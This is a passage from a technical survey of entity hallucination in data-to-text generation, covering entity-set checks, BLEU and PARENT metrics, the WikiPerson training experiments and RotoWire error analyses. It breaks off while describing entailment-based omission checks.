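# Entity hallucination in data-to-text generation: detecting entities the data do not contain, and choosing between a soft penalty and a hard rejection

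## Turning data into text, and what counts as an unsupported entity

Data-to-text generation produces prose from structured input such as a table, a database record or a set of facts. Data-to-text systems write weather forecasts from time series, match reports from basketball statistics, captions from chart data and short biographies from the fact boxes on Wikipedia pages. Rebuffel, Roberti and colleagues (2021) say in *Controlling Hallucinations at Word Level in Data-to-Text Generation* that a good output must express all the required information (coverage) and contain nothing that the input does not cover (adequacy). Early systems followed rules that experts wrote by hand. Neural networks instead learn from pairs of tables and texts. They write fluently, but they also add or distort information, and researchers call these errors hallucinations. An entity hallucination involves a name, place,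 date, organisation or similar item.

Newer models make fewer of these errors, but still too many to ignore. In *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*, Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent (2026) used GPT-5.1 to count errors of all kinds in texts that other models wrote from five types of data. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model several generations old, made 0.12 errors per text when describing Wikidata entries, 0.76 when summarising weather data and 1.05 when describing mobile phones. A small open model with 1.7 billion parameters made 0.74, 6.10 and 1.22 errors per text on the same three tasks.

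### One table and two sentences

WikiBio is a dataset that pairs the fact box of a Wikipedia biography with the opening of the article. Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues (2019), in *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation*, take an example from it whose main records (a record is one attribute with its value) are these:

| Attribute | Value |
|---|---|
| Birth name | Michael Dahlquist |
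| Born | December 22, 1965, Seattle, Washington |
| Died | July 14, 2005 (aged 39), Skokie, Illinois |
| Occupation | Drummer |
| Instruments | Drums |

They then compare some possible outputs. Two of them open with Dahlquist's name and dates, but one ends by calling him "a drummer from Seattle, Washington" and the other "a drummer in the California band Grateful Dead". Both are good English, and a reader without the table can't tell that one is wrong.

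Entity-set comparison finds the difference mechanically. A program extracts the entities from the text, extracts the entities from the input, and lists those in the text that have no match in the input:

unsupported entities = (entities in the text) − (entities in the input)

The five entities in the input are the name, the two dates, "Seattle, Washington" and "Skokie, Illinois". The Seattle sentence has four entities, all in the table, so subtracting the input's entities leaves none. The Grateful Dead sentence has five, and the same subtraction leaves two, "California" and "Grateful Dead". Each of these gets a flag, which is a checker's verdict that an item is unsupported. A flag on an item the input supports is a false alarm, and an unsupported item without a flag is a miss.

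The extraction step relies on named-entity recognition. *Measuring text summarization factuality using atomic facts entailment metrics* (2024) defines this as finding the named entities in a text and sorting them into categories such as people, organisations, locations and dates. Off-the-shelf tools do this well on ordinary prose. In *Entity-level Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, Nan, Nallapati and colleagues (2021) checked ten news summaries by hand and found no recognition or matching errors, though ten is a very small sample. A matching rule must also treat "Obama" and "Barack Obama" as the same person, because a rule that is too strict produces false alarms.

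Precision and recall quantify the comparison. Precision is the share of a text's content that is correct, and recall is the share of the content it should include that it does include. Counted by entities against the table, the Seattle sentence has a precision of 4/4 and the Grateful Dead sentence 3/5. If the text should mention all five input entities, their recalls are 4/5 and 3/5, and neither sentence mentions Skokie. For a checker, precision is the share of its flags that are correct, so false alarms lower it. Recall is the share of the unsupported items that the checker flags, so misses lower it.

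### Two meanings of "reference-based"

Datasets for this task usually pair each input with a reference text written by a person. Dahlquist's reference text correctly describes him as a drummer in the Seattle band Silkworm, but Silkworm does not appear in the table.

A "reference-based" check can therefore mean a comparison with the input or a comparison with the human-written text, and the two can disagree. Nan and colleagues, who work on news summaries, write them as separate formulas. Let h be the generated text, s the source and t the human-written text, and let N count entities:

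precision against the source = N(h ∩ s) / N(h)

precision against the human-written text = N(h ∩ t) / N(h)

Suppose a system writes that Dahlquist played in Silkworm. The source formula counts Silkworm as unsupported because the table does not mention it, while the other formula counts it as correct because the human-written text does. If the system writes that he died in Skokie, Illinois, the second formula gives the sentence a lower score because the human-written text does not mention this, even though the table supports it. A check against the reference text can therefore approve an entity that the data lack and penalise one that they contain.

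BLEU, a score that researchers built for machine translation and long used as the standard measure here, has the same weakness. It counts how many of the n-grams in a text (runs of one to four consecutive words) also occur in the reference text, combines the four precisions into one figure between 0 and 1, and reduces it for texts that are too short. ROUGE is a similar score from summarisation that leans towards recall. Neither one looks at the table. Dhingra and colleagues report these scores for the two sentences above and for a third that stops at "drummer":

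| How the sentence ends | BLEU | ROUGE | PARENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| in the California band Grateful Dead | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| a drummer | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| from Seattle, Washington | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.84 |

BLEU ranks the false sentence first because its phrase about a drummer in a band shares more word sequences with the Silkworm sentence than the correct birthplace does. The false band name lowers the score only slightly.

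Dahlquist's case is typical of the dataset. Dhingra and colleagues had three crowdworkers judge each text in a sample of WikiBio references, and by majority vote 62% of the texts contained information that the table did not support. The judges' agreement was only fair (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.30, where 1 is perfect), partly because people differ on what one may reasonably infer from a table, so 62% is a rough estimate. In a separate comparison, raters who saw the tables preferred the best model's output to the reference texts.

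PARENT, the metric that Dhingra and colleagues designed for such data, compares a text with both the table and the reference text. For precision, an n-gram gets full credit if the reference text contains it. Otherwise it gets credit equal to w, the estimated probability that the table supports it. In the simplest version, w is the share of the n-gram's words that occur somewhere in the table, so "Seattle, Washington" gets full credit and "Grateful Dead" gets none. For recall, PARENT weights each n-gram of the reference text by the same w, so a sentence isn't penalized for leaving out "Silkworm". Recall also measures how much of the table the sentence covers. The final score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

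Across 13 settings of a single model, PARENT's correlation with human preferences was 0.76, against 0.41 for BLEU and −0.59 for ROUGE. Tuning that model by ROUGE would therefore have tended to select worse versions. On WebNLG, a dataset whose crowd-written descriptions stick closely to small sets of facts, BLEU did almost as well as PARENT (average correlations of 0.82 and 0.85). This is good evidence that the extra facts in WikiBio's reference texts caused most of the gap between the two metrics on that dataset.

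PARENT's scores for two individual texts matched people's preference between them only about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. That is too weak a basis for accepting or rejecting a single sentence. PARENT also gives full credit to a system that writes "Silkworm", because the reference text contains the word. Dhingra and colleagues accepted this, reasoning that a system with only the table to go on would hardly ever produce the name. That was a reasonable assumption in 2019, but a large language model trained on Wikipedia could well produce it from memory.

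Extra facts in reference texts also cause problems during training. Rebuffel and colleagues give the example of the cyclist Kian Emadi, whose reference text includes a birth date and a nationality that are missing from his table. A model trained on thousands of such pairs learns to open biographies with a birth date and a nationality, and it fills in likely values when the table doesn't provide them.

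### Contradicting the input and adding to it

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, divide hallucinations into two types. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the input, as when a basketball table gives the Houston Rockets 18 wins and 5 losses but the text gives their record as 18-4. An extrinsic hallucination adds something that the input neither supports nor contradicts, such as a claim that Houston has won two games in a row.

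This division does not line up with entity-set comparison, as some variations on the Dahlquist sentence make clear (the last two are made up for the purpose):

| Claim | Unsupported entities | Type | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| From Seattle, Washington | none | supported | yes |
| Played in Silkworm | Silkworm | extrinsic | yes |
| Played in the Grateful Dead | Grateful Dead | extrinsic | no |
| Born in Portland, Oregon | Portland, Oregon | intrinsic | no |
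| Born in Skokie, Illinois | none | intrinsic | no |

The Skokie claim passes the check because Skokie appears in the table, although only as the place of death. The Silkworm claim fails the check even though it is true. "Unsupported" therefore describes only the relation between a text and its input. An invented entity is an unsupported entity that is also false or does not exist, and distinguishing it from other unsupported entities requires knowledge from outside the table.

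In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), trained annotators read summaries of 500 BBC articles and found that over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations, or additions the article did not support, were false. One of the true additions was the year 2016, which a model attached to a London mayoral election although the article never gave the year. Models with broad pretraining already had the highest share of true additions in that study. Current models encode far more factual knowledge, so the 90% figure is a poor guide to how often their additions are false.

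Researchers also disagree about whether adding true information that is not in the source is an error. Maynez and colleagues accept additions that are factually correct and improve the summary. Dhingra and colleagues told their raters to count any addition against a sentence, even a true and valuable one. A practical argument for the stricter rule in data-to-text is that someone who reads a summary of a patient's record or a set of accounts needs to know that every item in it came from the source.

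*XQDT* (Efimov-Zhang, Song and Gardent, 2026) scores a text by labelling each fact as correct, incorrect, omitted or extra. In its example, the data contain five facts about Marie Curie. The text gets three right, gives her birthplace as Krakow instead of Warsaw, omits the year of her death, and adds that she moved to Paris and that Pierre Curie was her husband. Precision is 3/(3 + 1 + 2) = 0.50, because the incorrect fact and the two extras lower it, even though both extras are true. Recall is 3/(3 + 1 + 1) = 0.60, because the incorrect fact and the omission lower it.

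Extra facts were the hardest to locate when Efimov-Zhang and colleagues prompted GPT-5.1 to label altered WebNLG examples. The model reached an F1 of 82 on omitted facts, 78 on incorrect ones and only 18 on extras. Strict scoring probably accounts for part of the gap, because the model must find an extra fact in the text and write it out in the expected form, whereas the other labels attach to a fact already in the input. Models that the team trained for the task reached about 82 on extras too.

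People also find this judgement hard. For *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues asked crowdworkers who had passed a qualifying test to mark errors in data-to-text output, using labels that included "contradictory" and "not checkable". When the researchers reviewed 108 of these annotations, they considered only 49 fully correct. In the study by Song and colleagues, annotators agreed strongly on incorrect facts and much less on uncheckable ones.

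Some newer work defines these terms differently. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) redefines an extrinsic hallucination as one that is inconsistent with the model's training data, and an intrinsic one as a statement that contradicts the input or lacks support in it. An addition to a table, which is extrinsic under the older definitions, can therefore count as intrinsic. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) links the change to the move from specific tasks to open-ended generation, where there may be no source document. The older definitions are more useful when there is a table to check against, so they apply from here on.

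### Where a flag can take effect

When a detector flags an entity as unsupported, the developer must decide what to do about it. A soft penalty lowers the flagged text's score, probability or reward without ruling the text out. A hard rejection removes the flagged text, word or training example, or gives it no reward. Developers can apply either one at four points.

The earliest chance to reduce unsupported entities is in the choice of training data. Nan and colleagues deleted every sentence in the human-written summaries that contained an entity missing from the article. This removed about a third of the examples in a BBC dataset, but entity precision against the source rose from 93.6% to 98.2%, and ROUGE hardly changed. The same rule would remove far more of WikiBio, where most reference texts contain extra facts. BLEU can also fail to reflect the benefit of cleaner data. In *Towards Faithfulness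 in Open Domain Table-to-text Generation from an Entity-centric View*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021) trained a model on examples with few unsupported entities. Such entities became about five times rarer in its output, but BLEU fell by more than half.

The flag can instead be part of the training objective, or of the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce texts that score higher. Rebuffel and colleagues object that giving a whole sentence one score makes the training signal less precise, because a sentence like Emadi's is wrong in only a few words.

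A system that generates text word by word gives each possible next word a probability, and a developer can lower the probability of a suspect word or block it. One method that Ji and colleagues describe builds several partial sentences at once and lowers the scores of those in which the model is uncertain, since uncertainty tends to accompany hallucination.

The last chance to deal with an unsupported entity is in the finished text, which a system can rank below other candidates, discard or repair. *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection* (2021) describes a repair method that replaces unsupported entities with ones from the source, but a wrong replacement turned an extrinsic error into an intrinsic one. Sometimes the source held no correct replacement. Dahlquist's table, for instance, has no band to replace the Grateful Dead, and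 a program that used "Skokie" instead would produce a false sentence that still passes the entity check.

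## WikiPerson: comparing the entities in a text with its table

Liu and colleagues published the fullest version of entity-set comparison for tables. They wrote out their matching rules, had people check the resulting flags, and used those flags to change how they trained a text generator. Their dataset was WikiPerson, a collection of biographies. The reference texts cover almost everything in the tables but also contain a good deal that the tables lack.

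That imbalance comes from how the dataset was built. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2018), in *Describing a Knowledge Base*, paired each person's table from Wikidata, a public database of structured facts, with sentences from the person's Wikipedia article. They deleted any table value they could not find in the article, and any sentence that contained no value from the table. A sentence with just one table value therefore stayed in the dataset, along with any other facts it contained. For instance, the table for the Israeli footballer Silvi Jan lists her four teams, her birth date and her position. Her reference text mentions all of these, but it also gives dates that are not in the table, for when she signed with one club (1999), retired (2007) and returned (January 2009).

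The version that Liu and colleagues used has 250,186 training pairs and about 30,000 each for development and testing. The average reference text has 4.33 sentences and 88.3 tokens (words or punctuation marks).

### The matching rules and the two measures

Liu and colleagues extracted entities with Stanza, an open-source language toolkit. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (*Stanza*, 2020) report that its English model sorts entities into 18 types and reaches an F1 of 88.8 on a standard test set. Stanza's errors carry over to the check, which cannot flag an entity that Stanza misses.

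A record counts as covered, and the entity that mentions it as supported, under either of two rules:

- **Exact match:** a stretch of the text is identical to the record's value.
- **Filtered subsequence match:** the program removes stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of") from both the entity and the value. They match if the entity's remaining words all occur in the value in the same order. This rule applies to nine types, including people, places, organisations and events, but not to dates or numbers.

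The subsequence rule lets "Murray" match "Tom J. Murray" and "Jackson" match "Jackson, Tennessee", but an entity with a word that the table value lacks does not match. Applied literally, the rules would wrongly flag "American" when the table has "United States". They would also wrongly flag "born in 1894" when the table has "August 1 1894", because dates need an exact match.

Two measures summarise the results over a set of N pairs of tables and texts. For pair j, let pⱼ be the share of the table's records that the text covers, nⱼ the number of unsupported entities in the text, and lⱼ the text's length in tokens. L is the average text length.

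coverage = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / N

hallucination ratio = (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_N) / (N × L)

N × L is the total number of tokens, so the hallucination ratio is the number of unsupported entities per token, not the share of entities that are unsupported. BART, a pretrained language model from 2019 that Liu and colleagues fine-tuned on WikiPerson, had a ratio of 0.099. Its descriptions averaged 81.6 tokens, so they contained about eight unsupported entities each (0.099 × 81.6).

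The reference texts in the training set have a ratio of 0.096, or about 8.5 per description, so BART added unsupported entities at almost the same rate as the texts it learned from. Pretraining improved coverage of the table but did not reduce unsupported entities. Two models without pretraining covered only 89 to 90% of the records, against BART's 98%, and had slightly lower ratios (0.091 and 0.093).

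Because the ratio divides by length, it can also hide differences between systems. If a 40-token text and an 80-token text have the same ratio, the longer one contains twice as many unsupported entities.

### How often people agreed with a flag

To validate the check, Liu and colleagues drew 400 pairs of tables and texts, 100 from the training set and 100 from the output of each of the three models. Three annotators judged whether the text covered each record and whether each flagged entity was a hallucination. Their agreement was substantial (Fleiss' kappa of 0.71). A majority of the annotators confirmed 95.2% of the check's coverage decisions and 93.7% of its flags.

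The second figure, the checker's precision, is high. But if 6.3% of flags are wrong and a BART description has about eight flags, there is about one false alarm for every two descriptions. These errors hardly matter for a corpus average, but they would matter a great deal to a developer who rejected every text with a flag.

The annotators looked only at entities that the checker had already flagged, so the 93.7% does not measure how much the checker missed. Liu and colleagues warn that recall may be low because hallucinations are not always named entities. When they later compared systems, they therefore asked people to mark every hallucinated word, whether or not it belonged to an entity.

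### Tom J. Murray, three times over

One example from the test set shows both sides of the check. Tom J. Murray was a congressman from Tennessee, and his table has 13 records:

| Attribute | Value |
|---|---|
| Name | Tom J. Murray |
| Country of citizenship | United States |
| Occupation | District attorney |
| Position held | Delegate |
| Instance of | Democratic National Convention |
| Place of birth | Jackson, Tennessee |
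| Educated at | Union University |
| End time | 1914 |
| Member of political party | Democratic Party (United States) |
| Date of birth | August 1 1894 |
| Date of death | November 28 1971 |
| Conflict | World War I |
| Military branch | United States Army |

BART's description covers 12 of the 13 records and omits only "District attorney". It also says that Murray was a member of the U.S. House of Representatives, served in France, was a delegate to the Democratic National Convention in 1968 and 1969, and is buried in Oakwood Cemetery in Jackson. Applying the rules by hand gives five unsupported entities: the House, France, the two years and the cemetery. The text has just under 100 tokens, so its ratio is about 0.05, half of BART's average.

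Infoplease's *Thomas Jefferson MURRAY, Congress, TN (1894-1971)* reprints his entry in the official Biographical Directory of the United States Congress. According to the entry, he did sit in the House, was a delegate in 1928, 1932 and 1936, and is buried in Hollywood Cemetery. The entry mentions his wartime Army service but not where he served.

Liu and colleagues also show the output of two systems that plan the order of the records before writing the text. Their best system combines such a plan with a change to the training input. The table below lists the doubtful phrases from all three descriptions and how the check would treat each one.

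| System | Claim | Flag | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | Member of the U.S. House of Representatives | yes | yes |
| BART | Served in France | yes | unknown |
| BART | Delegate in 1968 and 1969 | yes | no |
| BART | Buried in Oakwood Cemetery | yes | no |
| BART | Died in Jackson | no | yes |
| With plan | Delegate in 1968 | yes | no |
| With plan | Union University is in Union, Tennessee | depends | no |
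| Best system | Graduated from the law department of Union University | no | no |

"Died in Jackson" passes only because "Jackson" matches the birthplace record, though the claim happens to be true. Whether "Union, Tennessee" passes depends on whether the recogniser splits the phrase. If it returns one place, the check flags it because no record contains both words. If it returns two, "Union" matches "Union University", "Tennessee" matches "Jackson, Tennessee", and the false location passes.

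The best system's description covers all 13 records, and Liu and colleagues describe it as free of hallucinated content. But the table shows only that Murray studied at Union University and finished in 1914, so the description's mention of a law department there is unsupported. It is also false, as Infoplease reports that Murray earned his law degree three years later from Cumberland University in Lebanon, Tennessee. The check passes the sentence because "Union University" is in the table and "law department" is an ordinary noun phrase that a recogniser would not be expected to pick out.

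The wording of the error suggests that the model learned it from other biographies. The official entry says that Murray "graduated from the law department of Cumberland University", and Wikipedia biographies of members of Congress often follow such entries closely. A model trained on many of them could easily learn the phrase as the usual continuation of "graduated from".

Liu and colleagues offer a similar explanation for Oakwood Cemetery. They argue that because the name is wrong, BART was imitating reference texts that end with a burial place rather than recalling a fact about Murray from its pretraining. One wrong name is weak evidence for this, because a model can also recall a fact incorrectly. Their experiments with the training data are stronger evidence.

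### Cutting sentences and discarding examples

Sentences near the end of a WikiPerson reference text are more likely to contain unsupported entities than those at the start, so the simplest remedy is to shorten the texts before training. Liu and colleagues found that BART's ratio fell along with that of the training data, from 0.099 with the full texts to 0.067 with only the first two sentences of each and 0.043 with only the first. Coverage fell too, from 98% to 90% and then 75%, because the later sentences also contain facts from the table.

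In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues tested how the coverage of the training data affects the coverage of the output. The full reference texts already mention 99.3% of the records, which leaves little to vary, so they kept only the first sentence of each. They then removed the records that this sentence didn't mention from the training tables, so that every remaining record was used. At test time, BART's coverage rose from 75% to 92%. Its ratio of unsupported entities to tokens also rose, from 0.043 to 0.063, although the reference texts were the same. They suspect that a model with less information in its input behaves more like an open-ended language model and fills in what seems likely. The texts also became longer (34.7 tokens instead of 25.5), so the number of unsupported entities per text doubled, from about 1.1 to 2.2.

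Selecting whole examples avoided this trade-off. Liu and colleagues ranked the training pairs by unsupported entities per token in the reference text and trained BART on the cleanest 5%, about 12,500 pairs, which is a hard rejection of the other 95%. As a control, they trained another copy on a random 5%. The next table compares these runs with the full training set, with truncation, and with the best system, which the next part explains. The entities per description are the ratio multiplied by the average length.

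| Training data for BART | Coverage | Ratio | Tokens | Unsupported entities per description | PARENT | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 98.3% | 0.099 | 81.6 | 8.1 | 52.54 | 31.16 |
| First two sentences | 89.6% | 0.067 | 40.9 | 2.7 | – | – |
| First sentence only | 75.4% | 0.043 | 25.5 | 1.1 | – | – |
| Random 5% | 98.4% | 0.094 | 61.7 | 5.8 | 52.46 | 26.76 |
| Cleanest 5% | 98.9% | 0.018 | 46.7 | 0.8 | 59.25 | 11.80 |
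| All pairs, extra entities in the input | 99.7% | 0.006 | 39.7 | 0.2 | 56.75 | 17.12 |

BART did almost as well when trained on the random sample as on the full dataset, except on length and BLEU, so it did not need most of the data. Training on the clean sample cut the ratio by four-fifths, raised PARENT by nearly seven points and left coverage unchanged. The resulting texts were 43% shorter than those from the model trained on the full dataset. Some of that shortening is intended, since leaving out unsupported statements makes a text shorter.

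Selection can be too strict. With the cleanest 1%, about 2,500 pairs, coverage dropped to 90% and PARENT to 49.66, below the score for a random 1%. With the cleanest 10%, PARENT was 59.63 and the ratio 0.020, so doubling the data beyond 5% changed little. A developer can discard 95% of WikiPerson and still have plenty of data, but a company with only a few thousand pairs could not. Researchers working on WikiBio have tried deleting or labeling single words instead of discarding whole pairs.

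### Putting the extra entities into the input

The best system used every training pair and discarded nothing. Instead of removing unsupported entities from the reference text, Liu and colleagues added them to the input. They did this within a two-step generator:

1. A planner takes the table and produces a plan, which gives the order of the records and the points where one sentence ends and the next begins.
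2. A writer turns the records and the plan into text. During training, its input also includes every entity that the checker flagged in the reference text.

For Michael Dahlquist, the drummer in the earlier example, the training input would contain "Silkworm" alongside the records from his table. Because "Silkworm" would then appear in both the input and the target text, the example would not train the writer to invent a band. At test time, the writer receives only the table and the planner's output. It rarely adds other entities because it has learned to use the ones it receives.

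The ratio fell to 0.006, or about one unsupported entity in every four descriptions, and coverage rose to 99.7%. Most of the gain came from the added entities. A planner and writer without them reached only 0.053, while a writer trained with them reached 0.015 even without a plan at test time. With only 100 training examples, the ratio was already down to 0.008, but coverage was only 79% and took thousands more examples to recover.

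The plan also affected the ratio, which rose from 0.006 to 0.029 when Liu and colleagues replaced the planner's output with plans taken from the test set's reference texts. Those plans sometimes contain a sentence with no records assigned to it, whereas a program removes such gaps from the planner's output. A writer given no records for a sentence will probably make something up.

This experiment also helps to explain the low BLEU scores. The writer, trained the same way each time, scored 17.12 with the planner's output, 29.12 with plans from the reference texts, and 53.33 when it also received the extra entities from those texts. More than half of the increase came from these entities, which the table does not contain, so a system with only the table loses BLEU for leaving them out. The short texts lower the score further.

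A more recent experiment on another dataset also found BLEU and a faithfulness score moving in opposite directions. Merimi, El Marrakchi and Satouf (2026), in *A Diagnostic Study of Faithfulness in Diffusion Language Models for Table-to-Text Generation*, tested LLaDA, a model with 8 billion parameters that fills in masked words over several passes instead of writing from left to right. With five worked examples in the prompt, its BLEU rose from 11.3 to 22.0, but its average score for whether the table implies the text, as judged by a separate model, fell from 0.78 to 0.52. Merimi and colleagues caution that a fluent sentence with one wrong entity can still score high on this measure. Still, a rise or fall in BLEU is poor evidence that faithfulness has changed in the same direction.

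PARENT also draws on the reference text, so it too understates the gain from leaving such facts out. The model trained on the cleanest 5% of the data scored higher on PARENT than the model given the augmented input (59.25 to 56.75), even though its hallucination ratio was three times as high. Liu and colleagues did not include the first model in their human evaluation, so it remains open which is better.

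### Errors that the ratio does not count

For the human evaluation, three annotators read 100 descriptions from each of four systems and marked every hallucinated word. They agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52), and the figures below are averages of their decisions. The "entities only" system is a variant trained to write from a list of the entities in each reference text, without any tables.

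| System | Flagged entities per 100 tokens | Words marked as hallucinated | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 9.9 | 20.9% | 81.6 |
| With plan | 5.3 | 15.3% | 53.2 |
| Entities only | 2.9 | 12.0% | 50.0 |
| Plan and extra entities | 0.6 | 8.1% | 39.7 |

The people and the checker ranked the four systems in the same order, so the ratio was a good guide to which system was better, but not to how much better it was. Between the top and bottom rows, the ratio fell by 94% and the share of hallucinated words fell by 61%.

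Multiplying by length gives about 17 hallucinated words in a BART description, which also had about eight flagged entities, so entities of about two words each could account for nearly all of those words. Descriptions from the best system had about three hallucinated words each, but only about one flagged entity for every four descriptions. Even if every flagged entity were three words long, more than three-quarters of the hallucinated words would lie outside flagged entities, in phrases like "law department".

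The best system does not appear to have replaced entity errors with vaguer ones that the checker can't detect. If it had, people should have marked more of its words as hallucinated than the results of the other three systems predict. A straight line through those three results predicts about 9%, and people marked 8.1%. A line through all four systems reaches zero flagged entities at 7 to 8% hallucinated words. Four points and moderate agreement can't establish much, but they fit a simple explanation in which every system makes a similar proportion of errors that involve no flagged entity, and the training changes removed only the other errors.

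The method makes that outcome likely. Liu and colleagues used the same checker, an entity recogniser with a set of matching rules, to prepare the training input and to score the output. The checker found no unsupported entities in the prepared training data. But when a reference text said "law department" and the table didn't, the recogniser found no entity to add to the input, so the pair still trained the generator to add such phrases. The checker also missed these phrases when scoring the output.

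The more a developer optimises the ratio, therefore, the less reliable it becomes as an estimate of all errors. Flagged entities accounted for most of what was wrong with plain BART's text but only a small part of what was wrong with the best system's, so halving the ratio again would barely change what a reader sees. False alarms also become a problem when the ratio is this low. If 6.3% of flags were wrong when the ratio was between 0.09 and 0.10, the checker was producing about 0.006 false alarms per token, which equals the best system's entire ratio. The false-alarm rate may well be lower on the best system's plainer texts, but nobody measured it there. Still, some unknown share of the few remaining flags must be mistakes, and training against those would teach the system to leave out facts that the table supports.

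### How the results have aged

Liu and colleagues published these results in May 2021, so the error rates reflect the models of that time. In *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch*, Lango and Dušek (2025) had six specialists read the output of three systems on 100 WebNLG inputs. A fine-tuned BART stated facts that the data did not support in 40% of its texts. Llama 3.3, a general-purpose model with 70 billion parameters, did so in 5% with only a prompt. A rule-based system that GPT-4.1 wrote in Python did so in none of its texts, and it omitted facts no more often than Llama.

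WebNLG's reference texts stay close to the data, so BART's 40% also shows that extra facts in reference texts are not the only cause of such errors. A model that works from a prompt never trains on WikiPerson's reference texts, so it can't learn to add facts from them. Cleaning the training pairs still matters for anyone who fine-tunes a model on text that people wrote for another purpose, such as a company's old reports.

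The problem persisted after large language models arrived. Song and colleagues cite a 2024 evaluation in which several open models with 7 billion parameters made at least one error in 76 to 86% of their texts.

*From Tables to Quantified Statements*, by Eida, Anand and colleagues (2026), adapts the 2021 measures to newer models and separates two questions that the hallucination ratio combines. Four open models wrote statements about small tables, such as "Most people over 70 are self-employed or retired". Grounding is the share of statements that refer only to things in the table, and accuracy is the share that are true of it. Grounding was between 96% and 100% for all four models. Accuracy, which a program checked by running code on the table, ranged from 49% to 94%. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest accuracy but perfect grounding. The program was somewhat too strict with that model, but people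 who checked a sample of its statements still judged only 56% to be true.

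## RotoWire, WebNLG and E2E: errors that matching names cannot find

A text can name only entities from its input and still be false. One input in WebNLG has three facts about a Pennsylvania monument to the 11th Mississippi Infantry:

| Subject | Property | Object |
|---|---|---|
| The monument | year of establishment | 2000 |
| The monument | location | Adams County |
| Adams County | neighbour to the north | Cumberland County |

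Faille, Gatt and Gardent (2021) report in *Entity-Based Semantic Adequacy for Data-to-Text Generation* that a system called CycleGT described a monument as established in 2000 and located in Cumberland County, Pennsylvania. The monument is in Adams County, but comparing entity sets misses the error because all three entities in the sentence (the monument, the year and the county) are in the input.

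Errors of this kind are common among the texts that people rate worst. Faille and colleagues examined 61 outputs from two WebNLG competitions. Each output mentioned more than 90% of the input entities but received very low human scores for meaning. In 40 of them, the entities were correct but the meaning was wrong, usually because the text stated a wrong or invented relation.

Matching names can also raise false alarms. A rule that requires the exact table value flags aliases and inflected forms, such as "showery" where the table has "showers". González-Corbelle, Alonso-Moral and colleagues (2022), in *Dealing with hallucination and omission in neural Natural Language Generation*, used a program to compare the weather terms in 272 generated Spanish forecasts with the values in their tables, without allowing for synonyms. The program flagged 46 hallucinations, of which a meteorologist considered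 12 admissible. One forecast mentioned hail where the table had only showers, which the meteorologist accepted because rain across a whole region can bring occasional hail. Whether that flag is a false alarm depends on how much inference the developer allows. The program also reported "high clouds" as omitted from a forecast that said "open skies", which the meteorologist considered a correct wording.

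### Extracting relations from basketball reports

Wiseman, Shieber and Rush (2017), in *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation*, introduced RotoWire, a dataset that pairs professional reports on basketball games with the games' statistics. A report averages 337 words and its table has 628 records. With that many records, almost any small number occurs somewhere in the table, so looking for names and numbers separately proves little. Wiseman and colleagues check whole records instead:

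1. A program pairs every entity in a sentence (a player, team or city) with every value in it, usually a number.
2. A neural classifier predicts which type of record each pair expresses, such as points or rebounds, or that the two are unrelated.
3. The program looks for the resulting record in the table.

The classifier should extract the record (Miami Heat, 95, points) from a sentence saying that the Atlanta Hawks beat the Miami Heat 103–95. If a system swapped the two scores, every name and number would still be in the table, but the record (Miami Heat, 103, points) would not.

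Relation precision is the share of extracted records that the table contains. The classifier that extracts the records was over 90% accurate on unseen data, but it found only about 60% of the relations it should have. The check therefore misses many false statements because the classifier never extracts them.

Wiseman and colleagues compared the measure with human judgement by asking crowdworkers to count how many facts in each sentence the statistics supported and how many they contradicted. The four systems below differ in how they learn to copy values from the input table. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

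| Text | Relation precision | Supported facts per sentence | Contradicted facts per sentence | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional reports | 92% | 2.04 | 0.70 | 74% |
| Joint copy | 48% | 1.65 | 2.31 | 42% |
| Joint copy, trained to reconstruct records | 58% | 2.33 | 1.83 | 56% |
| The same, with an added penalty term | 61% | 2.43 | 1.16 | 68% |
| Conditional copy | 69% | 3.05 | 1.48 | 67% |

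The two rankings agree except for a near tie between the best two systems. The crowdworkers marked a quarter of the facts in the professional reports as contradicted, which is implausibly high, so their counts are only a rough standard.

Thomson and Reiter (2021), in *Generation Challenges*, used a stricter one. Three screened annotators checked every statement in 60 texts from three RotoWire systems built between 2017 and 2020, and found about 20 errors per text:

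| Type of error | Number in 60 texts |
|---|---|
| Number | 474 |
| Word | 334 |
| Name (including days of the week) | 317 |
| Misleading in context | 51 |
| Not checkable | 37 |
| Other | 1 |

Only about a quarter of these errors were in names. Relation extraction can find many of the number errors, but it is less useful when a system had to calculate the figure, such as a half-time score, because no single record contains it. The word errors included 23 wrong uses of "double-double", which means reaching ten or more in exactly two statistical categories.

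A context error is a statement that is literally true but misleading because of the text around it. In an example from Thomson and Reiter (2020), *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, the statement that Marc Gasol scored 18 points for the Grizzlies is followed by the statement that Isaiah Thomas "added 15 points". Thomas did score 15, so the record is in the table, but he scored them for the other team. Thomson and Reiter note that such errors are rare in short texts. A check that examines one sentence at a time can't find context errors.

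Careful human checking took each annotator 20 to 30 minutes per text and cost about $30 per text in total. Thomson and Reiter invited other teams to find cheaper methods, and all the automatic entries did poorly on errors that involved calculation or inference.

### Entailment in both directions

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one text (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it, or does neither. Dušek and Kasner (2020), in *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference*, applied a general-purpose model for this task to data-to-text output, with no further training. Simple templates first turn each input fact into a sentence. The model then checks in two directions:

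1. **Omissions:** the generated text is the premise and each fact in turn is the hypothesis. A fact that does not follow from the text counts as omitted.
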